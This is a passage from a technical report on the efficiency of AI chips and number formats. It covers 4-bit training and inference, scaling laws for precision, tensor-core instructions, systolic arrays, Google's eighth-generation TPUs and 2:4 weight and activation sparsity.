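### Training in 4 bits

Training is harder to do in short formats than inference. Backpropagation produces gradients, the numbers that specify how to change each weight, and many of them are very small. If rounding repeatedly shifts them in the same direction, the errors add up over a long training run.

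For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA's researchers trained a language model with 12 billion parameters (mostly weights) in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained the same model in FP8 for comparison. When they switched the number format without making other changes, their models diverged early on, meaning that the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stopped falling and went up. They settled on four changes to prevent this.

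The researchers changed how the chip rounds gradients. Suppose a gradient is 0.1 after scaling. Ordinary rounding always turns it into 0, so it has no effect. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 with a probability of one in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. The researchers used this only for gradients, because it makes individual errors larger, and applying it to the weights caused a smaller model to diverge.

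They also spread out extreme values with a random Hadamard transform. For example, it turns the four numbers 8, 0, 0, 0 into four numbers of size 4, which suit a common scale factor much better. Applying the matching transform to the other matrix cancels the effect in the product. The transform takes extra computation, and the researchers used it only for calculating the gradients of the weights.

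The third measure keeps the weights consistent. Training uses each weight matrix once in its normal form and once transposed, so blocks that run along a row in one case run along a column in the other. The same weight can then round to two different values, in which case the gradients are computed for a different network from the one that produced the output. The researchers gave each 16-by-16 square of weights a common scale factor, so that each weight rounds to the same value in both cases.

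Finally, part of the network stayed out of FP4. Of the model's 62 blocks of layers, the first two and the last eight stayed in BF16. These ten blocks contain 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication. Embeddings, attention calculations and some other parts also stayed in 16 or 32 bits, as did the main copy of the weights. Even the FP8 model had three blocks in BF16.

With all four measures in place, the 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Removing any of the measures made the loss worse. Test results were more mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding tests and two points higher on multilingual tests. Each model was trained only once, so it's hard to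 tell how much of these differences is noise.

The final loss also depended on which 4-bit format was used. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, it was about 1.5% higher than BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. Both formats run at the same speed on Blackwell, so NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scale factors reduced the training computation by about a quarter, while adding a quarter of a bit per value.

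NVIDIA has since used 4-bit training for a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Training a second copy entirely in BF16 would have been very expensive, so the team copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with that of the NVFP4 run. The gap averaged less than 0.4%.

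That comparison probably understates the harm from 4-bit training somewhat. The BF16 copies started from weights that had already been trained in 4-bit for trillions of tokens, and they had little time to recover from any harm. The team justifies the method with earlier experiments, in which such a switch recovered most of the loss. The run also diverged late in training, but switching to BF16 didn't fix this, which suggests that the number format wasn't the cause. The final 16 of the 108 layers stayed in higher precision, along with the embeddings, the attention projections and several other parts.

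Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, made the direct comparison at a smaller scale. They trained two models on a trillion tokens each, an ordinary one with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. By combining the best parts of several published methods, they brought the final loss to within 1.2% of BF16's for the 8-billion model and within 0.81% for the other. NVIDIA's 2025 method was worse by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Those differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but most test scores hardly changed.

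The largest improvement came from combining a different way of keeping gradients unbiased with a better choice of scale factors. The new gradient method uses random rotations and a correction to each block's scale, and causes less error than stochastic rounding. Agrusa and colleagues also replaced the 16-by-16 squares used in 2025 with ordinary blocks, and the loss improved.

Keeping some layers out of FP4 still seems necessary. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits for every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, it diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with their improved method. They suspect that FP4 can't represent some numbers in those layers accurately enough, in which case better rounding won't help. They also found that the ranking of different methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Short runs with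 small models often work in 4 bits without keeping any layers at higher precision, but they are therefore weak evidence about large models.

### Inference in 4 bits and below

Inference avoids most of these problems because it computes no gradients, the weights no longer change, and engineers can take their time choosing scale factors. If accuracy still suffers, they can train the lower-precision model to imitate the original.

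NVIDIA did this for a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 version kept 99.62% of the BF16 version's accuracy, measured by the median over 36 tests. This loss is clearly small, though a median can hide larger losses on particular tests. On an interactive workload with AI agents, the NVFP4 version produced 2.43 times as many tokens per second as the BF16 version.

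The GPU's peak speed is four times as high at 4 bits as at 16, and the weights take up 3.6 times less memory. The gain of 2.43 times is well short of both. Some of the gap is expected, because NVIDIA mixed several precisions in the model and inference includes work other than multiplying matrices. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the number of bits twice, so each halving contributed a factor of about 1.56 on average.

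Below 4 bits, most methods shorten only the weights. In *QuIP#* (2024), Tseng, Chee and colleagues compressed the weights of existing language models to as few as 2 bits, though quality dropped noticeably at 2 bits. The chip expands the weights to a longer format before multiplying them. Shorter weights speed up a chatbot serving a single user, because its speed depends on how fast the chip can load the weights, but they don't help when arithmetic limits the speed.

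Ternary models go further and use very short weights from the start of training. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Ma, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft restricted every weight to −1, 0 or 1. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it, so the chip needs no multiplier. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, still had 8 bits. Ma and colleagues reported that their model, BitNet b1.58, matched a 16-bit model from about 3 billion parameters upward, after training on 100 billion tokens. In 2025 Microsoft released a model of this type with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, that performed about as well as other open models of its size.

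The ternary result is real, but it comes from models hundreds of times smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ternary training also keeps a high-precision copy of the weights for making updates, so the savings are mainly in inference. NVIDIA's specifications for Blackwell Ultra and Rubin list no matrix arithmetic below 4 bits, so a ternary model saves memory on these chips, but its arithmetic is no faster than FP4.

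### What scaling laws predicted

In 2024 there seemed to be good reasons to expect training to stop at about 8 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), fitted a formula to more than 465 small training runs. They treated lower precision as if it removed parameters from the model. For weights with $P$ bits, a model with $N$ parameters behaves like one with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1 - e^{-P/\gamma}\right)$$

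where $\gamma$ is a constant estimated from the runs. At high precision the bracket is close to 1, and further bits add almost nothing. At low precision it falls quickly, and the developer needs a larger model to get the same loss. Since a larger model takes more computation, there is a best precision for a given budget, which they put at 7 to 8 bits. They expected that going below 4 bits would require disproportionately larger models.

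They also found that storing a model's weights in fewer bits after training does more harm the more data the model was trained on. In their runs, extra training data could eventually make the lower-precision model worse. This matters for inference because developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens.

The largest models in that study had 1.7 billion parameters and saw up to 26 billion tokens, so predictions for frontier models were a long extrapolation. The constants also depend on the rounding method, which block scaling and the other measures have greatly improved. A year later, *Quartet: Native FP4 Training Can Be Optimal for Large Language Models*, by Castro, Panferov and colleagues, examined the same subject. As Agrusa and colleagues summarize it, errors in running the network reduce the benefit of its parameters, and biased gradients reduce the benefit of its training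 data. Better methods reduce both penalties, so the best precision becomes lower. Nemotron 3 Ultra shows that 4-bit training can work for a model of its size, though it doesn't prove that 4 bits is the best choice.

### How much is left

Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and they would gain less than the earlier ones because the parts of the calculation that don't shrink make up a growing share of the total. The 45 nm energy figures show this for a MAC that adds each product to a 32-bit running sum. Of the multiplication energies, only those at 32 and 8 bits are published, and the others are calculated from the square rule.

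| Length of the numbers | Multiplication (pJ) | With 32-bit addition (pJ) | Gain from this halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 3.1 | 3.2 | – |
| 16 bits | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6x |
| 8 bits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0x |
| 4 bits | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.0x |
| 2 bits | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.3x |
| 1 bit | 0.003 | 0.10 | 1.1x |

This is too pessimistic about the last two rows, because a designer can sum a whole block in a shorter adder before adding the result to the 32-bit total. But the trend is right, and by 4 bits the multiplier uses less energy than the adder, so shrinking the multiplier further saves little.

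Scale factors also take up a larger share of memory in smaller formats. With an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, a 2-bit format uses 2.5 bits per value, which reduces memory by a factor of 1.8 compared with NVFP4. If the coarser format needed a scale factor for every eight values to stay accurate, it would use 3 bits per value and reduce memory by a factor of only 1.5.

In training, the layers that have to stay in higher precision set another limit. If a fraction $h$ of the work stays in BF16 and the rest runs $r$ times as fast, the overall gain is

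$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/r}$$

On Blackwell, $r$ is 4 for FP4. The table uses $h$ = 15%, as in the experiments above, and assumes that a future 2-bit format would double the speed again. It covers only the linear layers and leaves out the overhead of transforms and scaling.

| Precision of the linear layers | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|
| All in FP8 | 2.0x |
| 85% in FP4, 15% in BF16 | 2.8x |
| 85% in FP4, 15% in FP8 | 3.5x |
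| 85% in 2 bits, 15% in BF16 | 3.9x |
| 85% in 2 bits, 15% in FP8 | 5.5x |

Going from 8 bits to 4 thus gains a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 in training, and going to 2 bits would gain another 1.4 to 1.6 if model quality didn't suffer.

Training quality would suffer, though, and the comparison of MXFP4 with NVFP4 gives an idea of how much that matters. In that comparison, making up one percentage point of loss took 36% more tokens. At that rate, widening the loss gap by about 1.1 points would cancel a 1.4-fold gain. Going from NVFP4 to MXFP4 widened the gap by one point, even though the formats use the same number of bits per element and differ only in how coarsely they scale. A 2-bit format, which has four bit patterns where FP4 has 16, would have to do about as well as MXFP4 just to break even. The 36% figure comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and could be quite different elsewhere,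 but 2-bit training looks unlikely to be worthwhile with anything like current methods.

Converting loss gaps to extra training tokens at the same rate also reduces the gains from 4-bit training considerably. The gaps of 0.4% to 1.2% in the 2026 experiments correspond to roughly 13% to 45% more tokens. After adjusting for those tokens, the 2.8-fold speedup over BF16 falls to between 1.9 and 2.4, which is not obviously better than FP8's 2.0. On Blackwell Ultra, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, the adjusted speedup is 2.4 to 3.0, so 4-bit training is better than FP8. The penalty may be smaller for developers who care more about test scores than loss, since the scores barely changed.

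Formats can shrink further for inference. If the pattern from 16 to 4 bits continues, halving the weights again to 2 bits would make inference up to 1.8 times faster for a user whose speed depends on memory, and perhaps 1.5 times faster on mixed workloads. Going to 1 bit would reduce memory by another factor of 1.7 at most. Even if both steps succeeded, they would reduce memory by about a factor of three, compared with the gain of 32 times that Dally attributes to number formats so far.

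Chips could also gain more from 4-bit formats without using fewer bits. Measured by the number of one-bit products, an FP4 multiplier is 16 times smaller than a BF16 one, but FP4's peak speed is 4 times BF16's on Blackwell, 6 times on Blackwell Ultra and 8.75 times on Rubin. Designers could raise this ratio further if they can supply the multipliers with data. NVIDIA's slides also propose spacing the representable numbers logarithmically. With four bits, that limits the rounding error to 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Multiplying numbers stored as logarithms only takes an addition, but adding the products is harder because the chip has to convert them back first.

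Researchers disagree about how short numbers can get, partly because they are discussing different numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter, and Tom's Hardware describes FP4 as the smallest format that still follows the usual floating-point pattern of sign, exponent and fraction. NVIDIA's researchers hope to bring all linear layers down to 4 bits and to extend the format to attention. The ternary models suggest that weights can go below 2 bits if activations keep more bits. For gradients and activations during training, the limit is probably close to 4 bits. For the weights of a finished model, it is probably closer to 2, but no chip in NVIDIA's current line has matrix units that can take full advantage of weights that short.

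## What do tensor cores, dataflows and sparsity gain?

Shorter numbers save little energy on a processor that needs a separate instruction for every multiply-accumulate (MAC). In the NVIDIA figures quoted earlier, a GPU instruction has an overhead of 30 picojoules, and a 16-bit MAC takes another 1.5. An 8-bit integer MAC takes about 0.3, so going from 16 bits to 8 would cut the total from 31.5 picojoules to about 30.3, a saving of about 4%. Shorter inputs would also take slightly less energy to fetch. The large gains from number formats therefore depended on tensor cores, which spread the energy overhead of one instruction over many MACs.

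### Matrix instructions

General-purpose processors (CPUs) have even more overhead. According to NVIDIA's slides, an instruction on the ARM A-15, a CPU core that reorders instructions as it runs, uses 250 picojoules, while a 16-bit addition at the same 28 nm node uses 0.032 picojoules, about 1/7,800 as much. Simpler processors waste less. Lecture slides from MIT (2023) reproduce a breakdown of the energy used by a small embedded processor: 6% goes to arithmetic, 42% to supplying instructions, 28% to supplying data, and 24% to clock and control. If it spent energy only on arithmetic, that processor would be about 17 times as efficient.

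Designers can eliminate instructions by building a fixed circuit for one task, or they can make each instruction do more. Course slides from Stanford (2025) illustrate both with the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. A fixed-function chip matches the speed of one CPU core using about a thousandth of the area and a hundredth of the power. Qualcomm's Hexagon processor is programmable, but its long instructions do 29 basic operations per cycle in the innermost loop of the same calculation.

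NVIDIA chose larger instructions. Its slides list the energy used by four of them. Adding the 30 picojoules of overhead to each and dividing by the number of MACs it performs gives the energy per MAC.

| Instruction | What it computes | MACs | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Total per MAC (pJ) | Gain if the overhead vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 21x |
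| HDP4A | Four 16-bit products and their sum | 4 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 6x |
| HMMA | Product of two 4-by-4 matrices, 16-bit | 64 | 110 | 140 | 2.2 | 1.27x |
| IMMA | Matrix product, 8-bit integers | about 512 | 160 | 190 | 0.37 | 1.19x |

The 512 is an estimate. At 0.3 picojoules per 8-bit MAC, 160 picojoules is enough for about 530 MACs, and multiplying two 8-by-8 matrices takes 512. The slides list the overhead of the four instructions as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but the first two are relative to the arithmetic and the last two seem to be shares of the total, so they aren't comparable.

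Matrix instructions gave a 14-fold gain at 16 bits, and removing all the remaining overhead would add at most another 27%. At 8 bits, it would add at most 19%. This source of improvement is therefore nearly used up, at least for large matrix products.

The table also shows why credit for past gains is hard to divide. From HFMA to IMMA, the energy per MAC fell by a factor of about 85. If NVIDIA had introduced the matrix instruction first and then the 8-bit format, the instruction would be credited with a factor of 14 and the format with a factor of 6. In the opposite order, the format would be credited with a factor of 1.04 and the instruction with 82. Dally's separate factors for number formats and complex instructions are therefore only one reasonable way to split a joint gain.

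According to Merritt, NVIDIA argues that complex instructions let a programmable GPU match the efficiency of dedicated accelerators. The energy figures nearly support this for matrix products, where a chip with no instruction overhead would use 16% to 21% less energy than these instructions do. However, the figures are for an old 45 nm process and leave out the energy needed to fetch data from more distant memories.

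Overhead takes a larger share of the energy again as numbers get shorter. A 4-bit MAC takes about 0.15 picojoules by the estimate used for number formats above, so 512 of them take 77 picojoules, and the 30 picojoules of overhead would be 28% of the total. Doubling the number of MACs per instruction would bring the share back to 16%. But large instructions waste work when the matrices don't fill them. If an instruction multiplies 8-by-8 matrices and the program has a single column of inputs, seven eighths of the multiplications are useless.

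Matrix units also don't speed up the rest of the program. Suppose other calculations take 5% of the time. If matrix products become 12.5 times faster, the whole program becomes only 7.9 times faster, and the other calculations now take 40% of the time. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that Google rebalanced the vector units in its newest training chip so that the chip can do more of this other work, such as converting number formats, while the matrix units are busy.

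### How a systolic array works

A matrix unit also needs to get its numbers without reading memory for every MAC. Google uses a systolic array, a grid of MAC circuits that pass data to their neighbours. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes how the chip reads data once and sends it through thousands of these circuits, which accumulate results without constantly going back to memory.

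In a weight-stationary array, each circuit holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, and running totals move from top to bottom. The layer from the first section has two inputs and two outputs, with weights 1 and 2 for the first output and 3 and 4 for the second. The top row of the array holds the weights for the first input (1 and 3), and the bottom row holds those for the second (2 and 4), so each column computes one output.

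The two examples are (5, 7) and (6, 8). The numbers 5 and 6 enter the top row, and 7 and 8 enter the bottom row one cycle later, so that each meets the right running total as that total moves down.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 2) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | – |
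| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The numbers in bold are the finished outputs. The chip loads four weights, reads four inputs and writes four results, which makes 12 memory transfers. If each of the eight MACs fetched its weight, input and running total from memory and then stored the new total, the chip would need 32.

The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a 128 by 128 grid, each input is read once and used in 128 MACs. Google moved from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256 with the Trillium generation of 2024, according to its history of the TPU. The saving can be estimated roughly from NVIDIA's energy figures. Reading a 32-bit word from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules, as given earlier, so reading an 8-bit input takes about 1.25. Reading a 32-bit running total and writing it back takes about 10, if writing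 takes as much energy as reading. Spread over 128 MACs, these memory accesses take 0.09 picojoules per MAC, compared with 0.3 for the arithmetic. A 256-wide grid halves the memory energy per MAC and lowers the total by about 11%. Doubling the width again would save only 6% more.

Larger grids are also harder to keep busy. In the example, half of the 16 available slots are empty, because the data take time to reach the far corner and to drain out. For *m* examples and a grid with *n* rows and columns, the calculation takes

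$$m + 2n - 2$$

cycles, and each circuit works in *m* of them. With 4,096 examples, a 128-wide grid is busy 94% of the time and a 256-wide grid 89%. With 128 examples, the figures fall to 34% and 20%. Real chips do better than this by starting on the next block of data before the previous one has drained, but they need enough work to fill the gaps.

### Tiling and the energy that remains

Most matrices are much larger than the grid, so software cuts them into blocks, or tiles, that fit into on-chip memory. Tiling saves energy because more distant memory takes more energy to access. According to NVIDIA's slides, accessing a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules in a nearby memory of a few kilobytes, 50 in an on-chip memory of several megabytes, and 640 in external DRAM.

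Suppose the chip keeps a square block of running totals, *b* by *b*, in its own memory. At each step it loads *b* numbers from each of the two matrices and does *b*² MACs with them. That is 2/*b* loads per MAC. An 8-bit number from external memory takes 160 picojoules, so the energy for external memory is

$$\frac{2 \times 160}{b} = \frac{320}{b}\ \text{picojoules per MAC}$$

| Side of the block | External memory energy per MAC (pJ) | Space for the running totals |
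|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 4 bytes |
| 128 | 2.5 | 64 kilobytes |
| 1,024 | 0.31 | 4 megabytes |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 64 megabytes |

Without tiling, fetching the data would take about a thousand times as much energy as the arithmetic. With blocks of 1,024, the two are about equal. With newer DRAM, at the 5 picojoules per bit cited in the first section, blocks of about 270 are enough to make them equal. Halving the traffic again takes four times as much on-chip memory. Tiling can't help a chatbot with a single user, because the chip uses each weight only once per token however it arranges the blocks.

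These techniques have changed where chips use energy. In NVIDIA's breakdown for an accelerator, the arithmetic circuits appear to take 47% of the energy, the on-chip buffers for inputs, weights and running totals another 47%, and moving data between them 6%. In the embedded processor described above, arithmetic took only 6%. Eliminating all energy use except arithmetic would make the accelerator 2.1 times as energy-efficient. Halving the energy of the buffers, a more realistic aim, would make it 1.3 times as efficient. Dally lists better tiling, better memory circuits and memory stacked on top of the processor as ways to lower memory energy. The breakdown doesn't include external memory, so a chip that spends much of its time loading weights may have more to gain.

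NVIDIA's 5 nm test chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 for the H100 in the slides, but this gap overstates the remaining room for improvement. The test chip used 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, half of its input values were zeros, and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Its clock speed ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz. If the lowest voltage goes with the lowest speed, as is usual, matching the chip's full-speed output would take nearly 12 times as much silicon. Running at low voltage saves electricity by using more chips, not by improving the dataflow.

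### Google's separate chips for training and inference

The best balance between arithmetic, memory and bandwidth depends on the task. Training processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight many times, while inference often has to answer a few users quickly. In April 2026 Google presented two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The specifications in the table come from Gupta and Mugazambi, and the last two rows are derived from those specifications.

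| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory (gigabytes) | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory (megabytes) | 128 | 384 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 1,930 | 1,170 |
| Simultaneous users needed, 4-bit weights | 480 | 290 |

A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in one MAC, or two operations, per user. Each user therefore adds four operations per byte loaded, which gives the numbers in the last row. The 8i needs fewer users because it has less compute and more bandwidth.

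Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized the 8i's larger on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models. A KV cache stores a language model's intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation, and the model reads them again for each new token. Users can't share this data as they share the weights.

Google reports that the 8t trains large models with up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, Ironwood, and that the 8i offers up to 80% more performance per dollar for inference. Both deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. It is hard to tell how much of these gains comes from specialization, because Google compares each chip only with Ironwood, and the 8t also gained 4-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of its matrix units. According to Tom's Hardware, both chips use TSMC's N3 family of manufacturing processes and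 the same type of memory, so comparing them with each other would reveal more about the effect of design.

The 8t's specified peak arithmetic rate is 1.25 times the 8i's, and the 8i's specified bandwidth is 1.32 times the 8t's. For a task limited by either arithmetic or bandwidth, choosing the right chip gains about 30% at most. The gain could be larger for tasks whose data fit into 384 megabytes but not 128, or that spend much of their time waiting for other chips.

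Specializing a chip is risky because models may change before it is ready. Vahdat notes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google had to predict the demand for inference several years ahead. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, a survey of commercial AI chips, observe that accelerators used to focus on multiplying matrices by matrices. Generative models more often multiply matrices by single vectors, which needs high memory bandwidth. Chips with many multipliers but slow memory therefore suit generative models less well than they suited older ones.

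Google's Ironwood chip has four SparseCores, which look up scattered entries in large tables, a common task in recommendation systems. The 8t keeps such units, but in the 8i Google replaced them with an engine that combines results from different cores, because generating text with a language model requires this constantly. The engine cuts the on-chip delay of these operations by up to a factor of five.

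How much performance a wrong guess loses depends on what the designers left out. Vahdat points out that both new TPUs can run a variety of workloads, so a customer who trains a model on the 8i would lose only about a fifth of the arithmetic speed, and perhaps more because of the network. By contrast, NVIDIA customers who use 8-bit integers lost a factor of 24 in arithmetic speed on Blackwell Ultra.

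Separate chips for inference have existed before. Reuther and colleagues list Amazon's Inferentia alongside Trainium, and Google's earlier TPU4i alongside the TPU4. But the variety is growing. In November, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems in the same generation. The 8i Max has twice the arithmetic, on-chip memory and bandwidth of the 8i, and the 8tx is for confidential inference and small-scale training. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the 8i Max puts two chips on one package, so its doubled performance comes from more silicon. That month Google Cloud still listed all four systems as "coming soon".

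### How 2:4 sparsity works

Tensor cores and dataflows reduce the energy used per MAC, whereas sparsity reduces the number of MACs. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can prune the network by setting them to exactly zero. Multiplying by zero wastes energy, but a chip may spend more time searching for the non-zero weights than it saves by skipping the zeros. NVIDIA therefore uses a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so that every circuit gets the same amount of work.

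If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7 and the inputs are 5, 7, 6 and 8, pruning keeps the two weights largest in magnitude, 0.9 and −0.7, and stores a 2-bit index with each to record its position. The chip uses the indices to select the inputs 5 and 8, and calculates 0.9 × 5 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.1 with two MACs. All four weights would have given −0.6, and the model has to be trained to tolerate such errors.

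Because the chip does half as many MACs, its peak speed doubles. Memory use falls by less than half because of the indices. If the original weights have *k* bits, the saving is a factor of

$$\frac{2k}{k+2}$$

which gives 1.78 at 16 bits, 1.6 at 8 bits and 1.33 at 4 bits. Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, and it is usually the one with the weights, since developers can prune it in advance.

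Shorter number formats can also speed up a model, and Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared them with sparsity on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Sparsity was the worse choice whenever a shorter format was available. With 2:4 sparsity, 16-bit arithmetic ran at 74% to 89% of the speed of FP8 without sparsity, and its errors were at least five times as large.

Pruning deletes information that extra precision cannot restore. For random numbers drawn from a bell curve, 2:4 pruning causes a relative error of 36%, even if the remaining values keep all 16 bits. A 2:4 matrix with 8-bit values takes up as much memory as a full matrix of 5-bit integers, which has an error of only 5.5%. Rounding error roughly doubles with every bit removed, so the full matrix becomes as inaccurate as the pruned one only below 3 bits per value.

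### Speed and accuracy on language models

Sparsity can still help when a chip is already using its shortest number format. Qin measured how much 2:4 sparsity sped up linear layers compared with dense layers (those without sparsity) at the same precision, then tested a whole 8-billion-parameter model on an H100.

| What Qin measured | Speed relative to the dense version |
|---|---|
| Linear layers in FP8, L40S | 1.65x |
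| Linear layers in FP8, H100 | 1.42x |
| Linear layers in FP8, RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | 1.33x |
| Linear layers in NVFP4, RTX PRO 6000 | 1.40x |
| Whole model in FP8, reading prompts | 1.27x |
| Whole model in FP8, writing for one user | 1.18x |
| Whole model in FP8, writing for 64 users | 1.16x |

The whole model gains less than its linear layers because attention and other parts don't become sparse. The gain also depends on software. In the same test with 16-bit numbers, the sparse model was no faster than the dense one, although the layers alone can run 1.44 times as fast on an H100. *SparseForge* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.40 to 1.44 times for a 7-billion-parameter model on the H800, a version of the H100, with NVIDIA's inference software.

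Sparsity can deliver the full twofold speedup. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 2.03 to 2.08 times on the older A100 with large 8-bit integer matrices. The speedup exceeded 6 times on the B200, but only because the baseline, NVIDIA's software for dense 8-bit integers, ran poorly on that chip.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. Qin tested versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

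| Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The model in the last row is Sparse-Llama, which other researchers retrained on different data. Its mathematics score is at least as good as the dense model's, given a margin of error of about six points, but its perplexity is still 29% higher. In terms of loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the gap is about 14%, compared with roughly 1% for the 4-bit training runs described earlier. The different data may explain part of this gap. Still, a good score on one mathematics test is weak evidence that the sparse model has lost nothing.

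Shao and colleagues found much greater damage. They fine-tuned three versions of the language model Qwen3 with identical training settings. The dense version averaged 54.0% on reasoning tests and the 2:4 version 15.3%. The third version, which used a milder 6:8 pattern that removes only two of every eight weights, averaged 51.6%. The jump from 30.8% to 63.2% suggests that 2:4 models need long retraining before they can reason again, which would make these results compatible with Qin's.

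NVIDIA's hardware doesn't support 6:8 sparsity, but Shao and colleagues convert it to the 2:4 pattern, which the hardware does support. They cover each group of eight weights with three overlapping windows of four, at positions 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. Each window takes up to two of the non-zero weights, so together they hold all six. The windows only rearrange the weights, so the result is exact. The group grows from eight positions to twelve, which takes 1.5 times as much work, but the sparse hardware runs twice as fast. The expected speedup is 2 / 1.5 = 1.33, and the team measured 1.33 for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100. Shao and colleagues also prove that the speedup from any such rearrangement can't exceed the inverse of the share of weights that remain, so keeping three quarters of the weights limits it to 1.33.

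Blackwell uses a different sparsity pattern for 4-bit numbers, which keeps two of the four pairs of neighbouring weights in each group of eight. This is more restrictive, because keeping a large weight can mean keeping a useless neighbour too. After retraining on a billion tokens, Qin's model scored 13.2% on GSM8K with this pattern, while the dense 4-bit model scored 46.0%. Developers also can't reuse existing 2:4 models, since converting Sparse-Llama to pairs discards a third of its remaining weights. Longer retraining might restore the accuracy, but Qin's comparison didn't include it.

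Few developers use 2:4 sparsity. NVIDIA has supported it in every GPU generation since the A100's, but vLLM, open-source software that many companies use to run language models, removed support for it in 2026. Qin reports that the maintainers of vLLM and a related compression tool gave low use as the reason. Dally's factor of two is therefore correct for peak performance, but sparsity has added little to delivered performance. If Qin's 1.27 replaced Dally's factor, sparsity's share of the 2012–2022 gain would fall from 10% to under 4%.

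Better kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip, could close some of the gap between 1.33 or 1.65 and the promised factor of two. Closing it completely would make linear layers another 1.2 to 1.5 times faster. Dally also suggests pruning more than half of the weights, but current language models seem to tolerate less pruning than the half that 2:4 sparsity requires.

### Activation sparsity

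Dally also suggests skipping zeros in the activations. Older networks produced many zeros because they replaced every negative number with zero. Most recent language models use smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, so developers have to create the zeros. Qin cites work from 2024 to 2026 that brings back the older functions, sets small activations to zero without retraining, or forces activations into patterns such as 2:4.

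Unlike weights, activations change with every input, so the chip has to prune them as it runs. In Qin's tests, this preparation took 9% to 24% of the total time in FP8. Linear layers with many tokens still ran 1.29 to 1.59 times as fast as dense ones, a slightly smaller speedup than with sparse weights. The preparation has to be efficient, though, and the choice of software makes a large difference. On an H100, a specially written kernel pruned and packed one large matrix in 280 microseconds, while the method in NVIDIA's library took 9,369 microseconds.

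With only 128 tokens at a time, as in generating text for many users, sparse arithmetic ranged from 7% slower to 3% faster than dense arithmetic. The chip still has to load all the weights, which takes most of the time. Pruning the attention probabilities, which determine how much each earlier token counts, slowed that step to about half its dense speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

A single user can benefit in another way. If an input is zero, the chip doesn't need the weights that would multiply it and can avoid loading them. But different users have zeros in different places. If a fraction *s* of the inputs is zero, independently for each of *m* users, the share of weights to load is

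$$1 - s^m$$

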